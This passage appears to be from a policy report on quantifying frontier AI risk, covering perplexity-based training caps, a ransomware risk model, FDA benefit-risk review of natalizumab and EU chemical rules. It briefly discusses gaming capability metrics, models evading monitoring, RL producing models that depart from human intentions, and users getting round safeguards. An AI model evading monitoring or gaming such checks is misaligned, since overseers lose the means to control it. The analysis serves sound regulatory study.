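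Still, figures have advantages. Two experts may agree that an attack is "unlikely" and discover that they disagree only when one writes 10% and the other 0.01%. An official who must reject any project whose costs exceed its benefits can cite that rule when a powerful politician wants a dam that fails the test. Chemical regulators similarly use fixed cancer-risk thresholds, such as one in a million. Critics of a published estimate can also identify the assumption they reject and recalculate.

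That argument is a good defence of figures that come with their working and a rule for using them. It is a much weaker defence of a bare 0.1% in a box, which doesn't show critics where they disagree or limit what the official can do.

### A precise figure for the wrong thing?

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue about perplexity, a different kind of figure that they can measure to several decimal places. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt it as a shared metric to inform safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to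 how smart AI gets, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

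Log-perplexity is not a ritual number, because anyone with the model and the text can recompute it, it responds to events, and under Pachocki's proposal a major decision would depend on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster.

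The objection to using pretraining loss as a limit is that it leaves out too much. OpenAI's figures describe models after pretraining, when they have learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can add much ability without changing the pretraining figure. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

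Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that, on OpenAI's own chart, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. A regulator watching only perplexity would have missed most of the progress in that period.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested perplexity against outcomes, as defenders of any risk figure should. He adjusted the perplexities of 19 openly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, for differences in how they split text. He then compared them with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point annual rise for the best open models. If that ratio held for the leading companies,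 a cap based on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and the ratio has a wide confidence interval, from 35% to 75%.

A developer could also game the cap. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every Z in the test text, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An auditor would catch this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry more about subtle changes to the training data or objective, where it may be unclear what counts as gaming. Kaplan thinks companies could make the loss look worse with almost no harm to the model.

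Companies can disagree on the figure even without cheating. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of one quarter. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 4. If the software splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, although the model predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit. An outside body could fix this by measuring every company's models on the same text and adjusting for token length, much as Ivanov did.

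Kaplan's third objection is the most serious because it concerns how companies would respond to the cap. If a law or agreement limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The capped figure could therefore stay steady while developers moved to a riskier way of making models stronger.

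Larsen and colleagues would still prefer the cap to nothing. They think it is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, since it at least limits something measurable, and they see its omissions as a reason to add other limits later. Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the value. Kaplan would track not only loss but also a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

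Those additions would make the cap a better measure of when a model has become dangerous enough to require stronger evidence of safety, but they would not provide that evidence. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers could pass a limit once they had, for example, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Somebody would still have to decide whether the new method worked, and a model's perplexity would not help them do so.

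## The case for requiring numerical estimates of AI risk

Several researchers think that a regulator who receives a number produced only to satisfy a requirement should ask for a better one, not stop asking for numbers. They think developers can produce useful estimates for at least some AI risks, and that a regulator who accepts a rating such as "moderate" excuses developers from the hardest part of risk assessment.

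Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, make the case for risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They start from the fact that developers accept some risk with every release. A company that releases a model may be accepting, say, a 0.01% rise in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon, even if nobody there has written the figure down.

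Proponents also argue that the public cares about harm, which a capability score does not measure. Two models with the same biology score can pose very different risks if anyone can download one and the other has good safeguards. A company that sets one tier for biology and another for hacking, without a common unit such as expected deaths or dollars lost, may tolerate a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing.

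After months of work on a model, a company has a strong incentive to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable, however high it is. A risk limit set before that work begins makes this harder. It also lets engineers choose the cheapest safeguard that meets the limit, so the law need not name safeguards that may soon be obsolete.

Some regulators already use numerical estimates of risk. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a single plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

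*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) adds that scenarios without estimates cannot support trade-offs. Suppose a developer can afford either a filter for biology questions or a team that hunts for criminal accounts. Detailed, plausible scenarios of the harm each is meant to prevent don't help it choose. A ranking would be enough for that choice, but the developer needs something closer to a number to weigh a safeguard against its cost, or a model's risks against its benefits.

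### What developers leave out

Developers have mostly declined to give such numbers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally set no quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a figure for how much risk they are prepared to accept. The scoring came from SaferAI, a French non-profit that also builds quantitative risk models, so the criteria favoured numbers, but anyone can check the published frameworks for such a figure.

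The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made a related complaint in its 2025 paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A company that plans to keep building until a test reveals a dangerous ability, and to add safeguards then, is betting that the test will work, that the safeguards will be ready and that they will hold. If the company is 90% sure of each, and the three are independent, it should be only 73% sure of all three. If its framework doesn't include such figures, the company doesn't have to defend them.

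This is a good reason to ask for numbers, but it also raises a problem for people who want to require them. If nobody has good grounds for being 90% sure, requiring developers to give a number won't provide those grounds.

Koessler and colleagues advise against basing decisions directly on estimates of frontier AI risk, because they consider the estimates too unreliable and worry that companies would understate them. Somebody would also have to choose the acceptable level of risk, and other industries offer little guidance. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted frequency ranges from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They therefore recommend that companies set a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would breach it, and decide mainly by testing for those capabilities.

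### A ransomware model, step by step

That plan needs a model that connects capabilities to harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models for cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In its main example, a ransomware gang of about ten professionals breaks into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in the firm's internet-facing software. The gang copies the firm's files, encrypts its systems, and demands money to unlock the systems and keep the files private.

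Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage without AI, using the number of gangs, the attempts each gang makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the cost when it does. To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and assumed that the attack fails if any stage fails. The low and high values below are their 5th and 95th percentiles, except in the damage row, which adds their figures for ransom and recovery.

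| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Mapping the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gathering files | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the malware remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
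| Sending the files out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m |

Multiplying the most likely values of the nine stage probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. Ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, so 128 of the 2,000 attacks succeed. At $0.8 million per successful attack, the damage is about $102 million a year.

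Some of these inputs are shaky. To reach ten gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 criminals or groups rent ransomware from its makers. They estimated how many of those are ten-person gangs, how many attack firms of this size, how many both steal and encrypt data, and how many get in this way. Their sources gave different figures for the share that both steal and encrypt, and they chose 40% because it was the most directly usable. At 80%, their estimates of the number of gangs and the damage would both double.

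They did check the baseline against an outside figure. If all ransomware criminals earned as much as the ones in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. That is reassuringly close, but the comparison tests only the ransom part and nothing about AI.

Murray and colleagues then estimated what AI would change. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They asked cybersecurity experts what each input would be if the gangs had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For example, an expert might estimate how often a gang would break in with an AI that could exploit a particular flaw.

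Specialists call this kind of structured questioning expert elicitation. For this one scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. With ten inputs and five levels of difficulty, a full set came to 50 estimates per expert. SaferAI put the time at eight weeks and the cost at about $10,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

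Finally, Murray and colleagues combined the inputs in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The benchmark scores are at the top, so if a user raises a score, the network updates the estimates for the stages, the number of gangs and the other inputs, and then recalculates the damage.

### From $29,000 to $16 billion

Multiplying the most likely values hides how uncertain they are. The yearly damage is about $29,000 if every input in the table takes its low value and about $16 billion if every input takes its high value. Neither is a sensible estimate, because all twelve inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction at once.

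Monte Carlo simulation gives a more realistic range. A computer draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. High draws for some inputs usually offset low draws for others. The middle 90% of the results form the interval.

To save time, Murray and colleagues based their dollar intervals on the answers of five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. With the best AI of October 2025, 100,000 draws gave yearly damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. With an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the interval was $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times larger.

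Whether such a wide interval is useful depends on the regulator's limit. If the regulator would tolerate $5 billion a year from this type of crime, even the top of the range is acceptable, but if the limit is $100 million, the estimate can't show whether the risk is within it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Stages that depend on each other

The stages of an attack, like the aircraft programs written by separate teams, may not be independent. Suppose an attack has five stages, and each succeeds at half of all firms. If the stages are independent, about 3% of attacks get through all five. But if half the firms are careless and stop none of the stages, while the other half stop every one, each stage still succeeds at half of all firms, yet 50% of attacks get through.

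Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for the probability of each stage given that the previous one succeeded. This works only if the evidence is also conditional on the previous stage succeeding. For the stage of gaining administrator rights, they cite a survey in which 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor login. The survey covers companies in general, but those that already have an intruder inside may well be less careful about security.

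Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour when attacks succeed more often. If AI doubles the success rate to 12.8%, the damage in the example rises to $205 million. Attacks would then be more profitable, so the number of gangs might double too, raising the damage to $410 million. Or alarmed firms might improve their backups, which would reduce the damage. Experts can allow for new gangs in their estimates, but the network does not link the number of gangs to their profits. The published models also leave out any improvement in defences.

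One could skip the stages and ask experts directly how much damage to expect. Experts who consider the whole problem may be more likely to remember that criminals are drawn to profitable targets. But experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and a single overall guess gives the regulator much less to examine. It would be worth doing both and investigating any large gap between the answers.

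### Experts who never learn whether they were right

No data connect benchmark scores to the amount of real crime, so the experts cannot learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The correlation varied by expert, from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert put an input at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

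With simulated experts, the estimated damage fell in two of the nine scenarios when attackers gained the AI of 2025. The simulated experts argued that clumsy AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so part of the fall came from the shape of the ranges and not from any effect of AI on crime.

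For a regulator, the most serious omission from Murray and colleagues' model is the developer's own safeguards. The model assumes that criminals have full use of the AI, even though Murray and colleagues object that capability tiers do not show how much a safeguard reduces risk. They suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That number would be easy to add, but it would also be the easiest input for a developer to understate and the hardest to test against attackers who adapt.

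There is also no accepted method that regulators could impose. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, although the EU code requires it. They also point out that the methods used for reactors and aircraft rely on engineers being able to largely specify in advance how a system might fail, an assumption that fits large language models poorly.

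Quantitative modelling is least suited to loss of control, which also has no past cases to count. SaferAI's modellers advocate quantification but are taking a more qualitative approach to this risk. A rule requiring a number for each of the EU code's four compulsory risks would therefore demand more quantification of loss of control than even they are attempting.

A regulator could ask developers to place a risk in a numerical band, which is less precise than a single number but more precise than a word like "moderate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, describes a proposal to use bands that span orders of magnitude. If "moderate" had to mean a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, two companies could no longer use it for risks a thousandfold apart. Each company would still have to justify its choice of band, but critics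 would know what it had claimed.

### What a regulator could use anyway

Parts of the ransomware model are more reliable than its total. If attacks succeed 6.4% of the time, an AI that guaranteed success at every stage could increase the damage at most about 16-fold by raising the success rate, to $1.6 billion a year. Any further increase would have to come from more gangs, more attempts or costlier attacks. This limit depends on the baseline, but not on a guess about what AI can do.

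The same arithmetic can guide testing. Gathering files already works 90% of the time, so AI can raise the success rate of that stage by at most 11%. Running malicious code works half the time, so AI could double its success rate. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to test that stage first and to show which safeguard would interrupt it.

A regulator could also supply some inputs instead of leaving them all to the developer. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors. The regulator could provide the number of gangs, and the developer could estimate how much its model helps them. Developers would then have less room to adjust the inputs to reach a convenient total.

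The model also makes checkable predictions. It implies about 128 successful attacks of this kind a year without AI. If police and insurers found 1,000, and AI could not explain the difference, the regulator would know that the baseline was wrong and could look for the faulty input. An accurate prediction would not validate an estimate for a biological catastrophe, but it would be some evidence of the modellers' skill.

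Nuclear regulators once had a risk model whose detailed findings were useful even though they did not trust its overall estimate. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure by breaking it into smaller failures. Critics thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. But the study had also found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Two months after the announcement, a stuck valve and operator errors caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

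The reactor analysts had failure records for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for the safeguards on an AI model, so a regulator should trust a total risk estimate for an AI model even less than one for a reactor. The regulator can still require the developer to submit the stages of its estimate, the inputs and the reasons for each.

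## Structured judgement of benefits and risks: medicines

Drug regulators have much better data than anyone has on the safeguards of an AI model. Companies test most new medicines on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually alongside a comparison group, and count the outcomes. Even so, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reach their decisions through written argument under fixed headings, rather than by calculating them from those counts.

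US law requires a drug to be safe, but every drug can harm somebody. The FDA therefore takes "safe" to mean that the benefits outweigh the risks, as it explains in its guidance for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). A drug for multiple sclerosis may prevent hundreds of relapses for every patient who dies of a side effect, and no trial can determine how many prevented relapses would justify one death.

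In 2012 Congress ordered the FDA to "implement a structured risk-benefit assessment framework" so that the agency's reasoning would be more consistent and easier to follow. The law did not change the criteria for approval.

### Four rows and two columns

The framework is a table that FDA reviewers fill in with words. The "analysis of condition" row describes how the disease affects people and how severe it is. The "current treatment options" row describes how well existing drugs work and which patients they don't help. Reviewers complete both rows without reference to the new drug's results, and the answers affect how much risk they will accept. They accept more risk from a drug for a deadly disease with no treatment than from a vaccine for healthy people.

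The "benefit" row covers how large the drug's effect was in trials, how sure the reviewers are of it, and whether it would matter to patients, because a drug can improve a blood test without making anyone feel better or live longer. The "risk and risk management" row covers the harms, whether they are reversible, how strong the evidence is that the drug caused them, and how much a warning or a restriction on sales could reduce them.

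Each row of the FDA's table has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons. A critic can therefore accept the evidence on liver damage, for example, but reject what the reviewers concluded from it. The reviewers weigh everything together in a final box, and the FDA prescribes no formula for this.

The FDA asks reviewers to consider uncertainty in every row of its benefit-risk framework. Trial patients may be healthier than the people who will take the drug, a result may be due to chance, and the proposed safety measures may be untested in practice. Reviewers must decide what to do about these doubts, but they do not have to turn them into a probability. They can require another trial before approval, limit who may take the drug, or order a study afterwards. They can also refuse a drug that some patients want, if it would do more harm than good overall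 and nobody can identify the patients it would help.

### Natalizumab

The FDA had to make such a judgement about natalizumab (Tysabri) some years before the framework existed. The drug treats multiple sclerosis, a disease of the brain and spinal cord that often begins between the ages of 20 and 40. The standard drugs cut relapses by only about 30%.

Biogen Idec, which developed natalizumab with Elan, applied for approval in May 2004 with one year of results from two trials planned to last two years. In one trial, patients on natalizumab had 0.25 relapses a year, against 0.74 on placebo. In the other, everyone also took a standard drug, Avonex, and natalizumab cut relapses from 0.78 a year to 0.36. These figures come from FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2006).

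The FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis on 23 November 2004, on the understanding that Biogen would finish both trials. Every earlier drug for the disease had needed two years of data, but the FDA made an exception because natalizumab's effect was so large. About 1,100 patients had by then taken it for a year or more, according to *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by the FDA officials Jones and Katz. None of them had developed PML, a rare brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. By the three-divided-by-*n* rule, that record could not exclude a rate as high as about 1 in 370.

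Within three months Biogen reported two cases of PML in the Avonex trial, one of them fatal. After talks with the FDA, the company withdrew the drug on 28 February 2005. About 7,000 patients had received it on the market, none of them more than three doses. Biogen then reviewed its trials and found a third case, also fatal, in a patient with Crohn's disease.

An independent committee, chaired by a scientist from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), looked for more cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection, among patients from the natalizumab trials. Doctors examined 3,116 patients, scanned their brains and referred 44 to the committee, which confirmed no new cases. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for patients treated for an average of 18 months. Because this estimate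 rests on only three cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 360.

In a February 2006 briefing for outside advisers, FDA staff described the risk of PML as "not well-quantified" and thought it was unclear which patients should accept it. All three patients with PML had also taken other drugs that affect the immune system, so natalizumab alone might have been safe, but the data were too limited to show that. The benefit was much clearer. In the trial of natalizumab alone, disability worsened within two years in 17% of patients on the drug and 29% of those on placebo.

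The advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back. They also voted 7–5 to allow it as a first treatment, as reported in FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*. The FDA was stricter than that majority. In June 2006 it approved natalizumab for use on its own, generally for patients whom other drugs had failed. According to the new label, the absolute risk of PML "cannot be precisely estimated".

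### Selling a drug in order to learn about it

Biogen proposed a voluntary safety programme, but the FDA wanted a mandatory one. Under the resulting scheme, called TOUCH, every patient, prescriber, infusion centre and pharmacy involved had to register. Staff went through a checklist before each infusion, and if any answer was worrying, they had to withhold the infusion until the prescriber gave specific permission. If a centre failed to return the checklist, Biogen would normally send no more of the drug for that patient. Prescribers had to renew their authorisation every six months.

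Because TOUCH covered every American patient, the FDA could count both the cases and the people treated. By August 2008 PML had appeared in patients taking natalizumab and no other such drug, which ended the hope that it was safe on its own. In 2009 Biogen's head of drug safety estimated the risk at only 1.2 in 10,000, according to Practical Neurology, but many patients had not been on the drug for long, and the risk turned out to increase with time on it. *Changes in the Incidence of PML in Tysabri-treated Patients* (Hughes, 2011) gives the figures that the FDA added to the label in 2011: 0.3 cases per 1,000 patients over the first 24 infusions, then 1.5 per 1,000 over the next 12.

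Doctors can now distinguish patients' risks much more finely with a blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites a risk of 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative and 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels who have taken the drug for two to four years. The 2006 estimate of 1 in 1,000 was reasonable at the time, but it averaged over people whose risks differed almost ninetyfold. By February 2024 the overall rate was 3.43 per 1,000, above the top of the 2006 interval, which described much shorter treatment.

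It is harder to say whether TOUCH prevented many infections. Jones and Katz ended their presentation by asking, "Does it really help?" They had nobody to compare the programme's members with, since no American patient could get the drug outside it. The programme did clearly help the FDA learn who was at risk, and doctors can use that knowledge to keep the most vulnerable patients off the drug.

Even good numbers were not enough to decide whether a risk was acceptable. In 2011, Hughes, then deputy director for safety in the FDA's neurology division, listed "What is an acceptable level of risk?" among the unanswered questions.

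### Could a formula have decided it?

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, sets out benefits and harms in an effects table. Its assessors list the most important effects, give the results for the drug and the comparison group side by side, and note how strong the evidence is. They describe the disease and the existing treatments separately in the text. A shortened version for natalizumab, using the American figures from 2006, might look like this.

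| Effect | Natalizumab | Placebo | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapses per patient per year | 0.25 | 0.76 | Strong; similar result in a second trial |
| Disability worse within two years | 17% | 29% | Smaller gap in the second trial (23% against 29%) |
| PML | About 1 in 1,000 | None reported | Three cases, all with other immune drugs; long-term risk unknown |

A reader can take in the trade-off much faster from this table than from pages of prose, and a company cannot easily hide the bottom row. The FDA also invites companies to submit such tables. The EMA's assessors still have to explain in words why the good effects outweigh the bad ones, rather than add up the rows.

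In 2019 the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that a core group of large drug companies had been pressing the FDA for over a decade to adopt a quantitative formula (*Benefit-Risk Math*). In its guidance, the FDA accepts extra quantitative analyses for difficult trade-offs, such as surveys of which risks patients would take for which benefits. It does not consider them necessary in every case, and their results do not determine its decision. The FDA maintains that benefit-risk assessment "inevitably involves a qualitative, subjective judgment by the Agency".

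ISPE (2021), the international society for epidemiologists who study medicines, objected to that sentence in the draft. It wanted "often" instead of "inevitably" and pointed out that the FDA had recently used structured quantitative methods itself. It also complained that the draft did not make clear whose judgement was meant. The FDA added "by the Agency" but kept "inevitably".

Treating 1,000 patients with natalizumab for 18 months prevents about 770 relapses (0.51 per patient per year × 1.5 years × 1,000 patients). The 2006 confidence interval for the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) corresponds to between 0.2 and 2.8 cases among those patients over the same period. At the highest rate, the drug prevents 275 relapses for each case of PML, and at the lowest it prevents 3,850.

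Leaving aside the drug's other effects, someone who thinks one case of PML is as bad as 100 relapses should approve natalizumab wherever the true risk lies in the interval, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 5,000 should refuse it. For anyone in between, the decision depends on a risk that nobody knew precisely. Data cannot determine how many relapses are as bad as one case of PML, so judgement is inevitable. But the calculation shows when a better estimate of the risk would change the decision, and the FDA could reasonably ask for such calculations more often.

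### What makes it more than opinion

A company could also fill in the table's four rows with confident prose and call it structured judgement. The FDA's version deserves more trust because rules govern the evidence behind the table. Biogen had to state before its trials ended what each would measure and how strong the result must be. In the Avonex trial, the disability result passed narrowly. If the drug had made no difference, there would have been a 2.4% chance of a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed, and the agreed limit was 2.5%. FDA reviewers could call this result "marginal" because Biogen could not move the limit afterwards.

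The reviewers are also independent of the developer. They rejected Biogen's voluntary safety programme and restricted the drug more than most of their advisers wanted. Their independence has limits, since fees from drug companies pay for much of the review work, and the framework grew out of commitments that accompanied one of the laws authorising those fees.

The FDA publishes its reviews of approved drugs, so outsiders can check its reasons for approving them. It used to keep most of its rejection letters confidential, but in 2025 it began releasing them, starting with more than 200 in July. Companies can no longer count on being the only public source for why the FDA rejected their applications.

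Finally, the FDA can act on what it learns after approval. It made the 2004 approval conditional on completing both trials, and PML first appeared in one of them. A 2007 law gave the agency broader power to require later studies and limits on distribution when a drug carries serious risks.

### One trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA loosened one of these rules. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced that the default for approval would be one good trial plus confirmatory evidence instead of two trials. The confirmatory evidence can come from biology, animal studies, related drugs or patient records (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026). The FDA put the new default into revised draft guidance in June, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating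 Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

The change is smaller than it sounds. The law has allowed approval on a single trial since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that since 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug has been one.

Relying on a single trial still weakens the evidence unless the confirmatory evidence is good. If a drug does nothing, a conventional trial has about a 1 in 40 chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance that two independent trials both do so is about 1 in 1,600. A second trial can also reveal harms. The first two multiple sclerosis patients to develop PML on natalizumab were both in the drug's second trial. Had Biogen run only the first, PML might have been discovered only in ordinary clinics, where doctors could easily have mistaken it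 for another relapse.

The FDA is also relaxing its demands where large trials are impossible. In February it proposed a "plausible mechanism framework" for treatments made for individual patients (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). In October it announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, 2026). More flexible rules leave more to the reviewers' judgement, so it becomes more important that nobody pressures them.

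The FDA's leadership is also unsettled. Makary resigned in 2026, the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him, and on 30 November the health secretary named Sara Brenner as acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. An acting commissioner has not been confirmed by the Senate and may find it harder to resist political pressure over a particular drug.

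### Filling in the form for a frontier model

A developer of frontier AI would struggle to fill in the first row of the FDA's framework, because a general-purpose model treats no particular condition. Its benefits are spread over millions of people, from students to programmers, and no single trial could measure them. If the developer added them all up, the total might seem to outweigh almost any risk.

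The form works better for one ability and one group of users at a time. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a model should help people troubleshoot experiments with dangerous viruses. The benefit goes mainly to professional laboratories, which also have textbooks, colleagues and older models. Much of the risk comes from everybody else. The regulator could approve that ability for registered laboratories only, much as the FDA approved natalizumab for registered clinics. The model's usefulness for writing software would not count in favour of giving the public help with viruses.

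Patients who take natalizumab accept a risk to themselves for their own benefit, whereas the victims of a biological attack would not have chosen the risk. The FDA does consider harm to other people when it assesses vaccines and opioid painkillers. But in 1995 it approved OxyContin with a label stating that the tablet's slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, and abuse of the drug later became widespread. If trained reviewers with no product to sell can misjudge how people will misuse a drug, regulators should treat a developer's assurances about misuse of its own model with considerable suspicion.

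Drug companies, too, must explain to the FDA why a drug's benefits exceed its risks, but FDA reviewers then write their own assessment, and the company cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer's justification may be the only one that exists when the model goes on sale. The AI Office could at least write its own conclusions beside the developer's, with help from outside reviewers where it lacks staff. It could also agree on a test plan with the developer beforehand, as the FDA often does before the large final trials, so that the developer could not quietly drop the tests that went badly.

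The FDA learned about PML from three cases, two of them fatal, and Biogen could then stop shipping the drug. This is the hardest part to copy for AI, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the first biological attack with a model's help might kill thousands. Approving early and studying the results is therefore better suited to harms that first appear as small, countable incidents, such as ransomware attacks on single firms. For biological misuse, the regulator would need to count something well short of an attack, such as attempts by registered users to get round the safeguards, and decide before release how many would make it suspend access.

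## Hazard bands tied to required controls: chemicals under REACH

Unlike drug companies, which can count what happens to patients in a trial, chemical companies can't ask volunteers to breathe an industrial solvent for 20 years. They rely mostly on animal studies, laboratory tests and doctors' observations of exposed workers. For some harms, such as allergies, this evidence often shows that a substance is dangerous without showing how much of it is too much.

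The EU's main law on chemicals, REACH, has a procedure for risks that cannot be quantified. The law dates from 2006, and its name stands for the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Companies generally have to register any substance they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. From 10 tonnes, they must also assess its safety and, if it is hazardous, set out how people can use it safely. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs the system and publishes the assessment methods. Which method a company uses depends on what it can establish about dose.

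### When there is a safe dose

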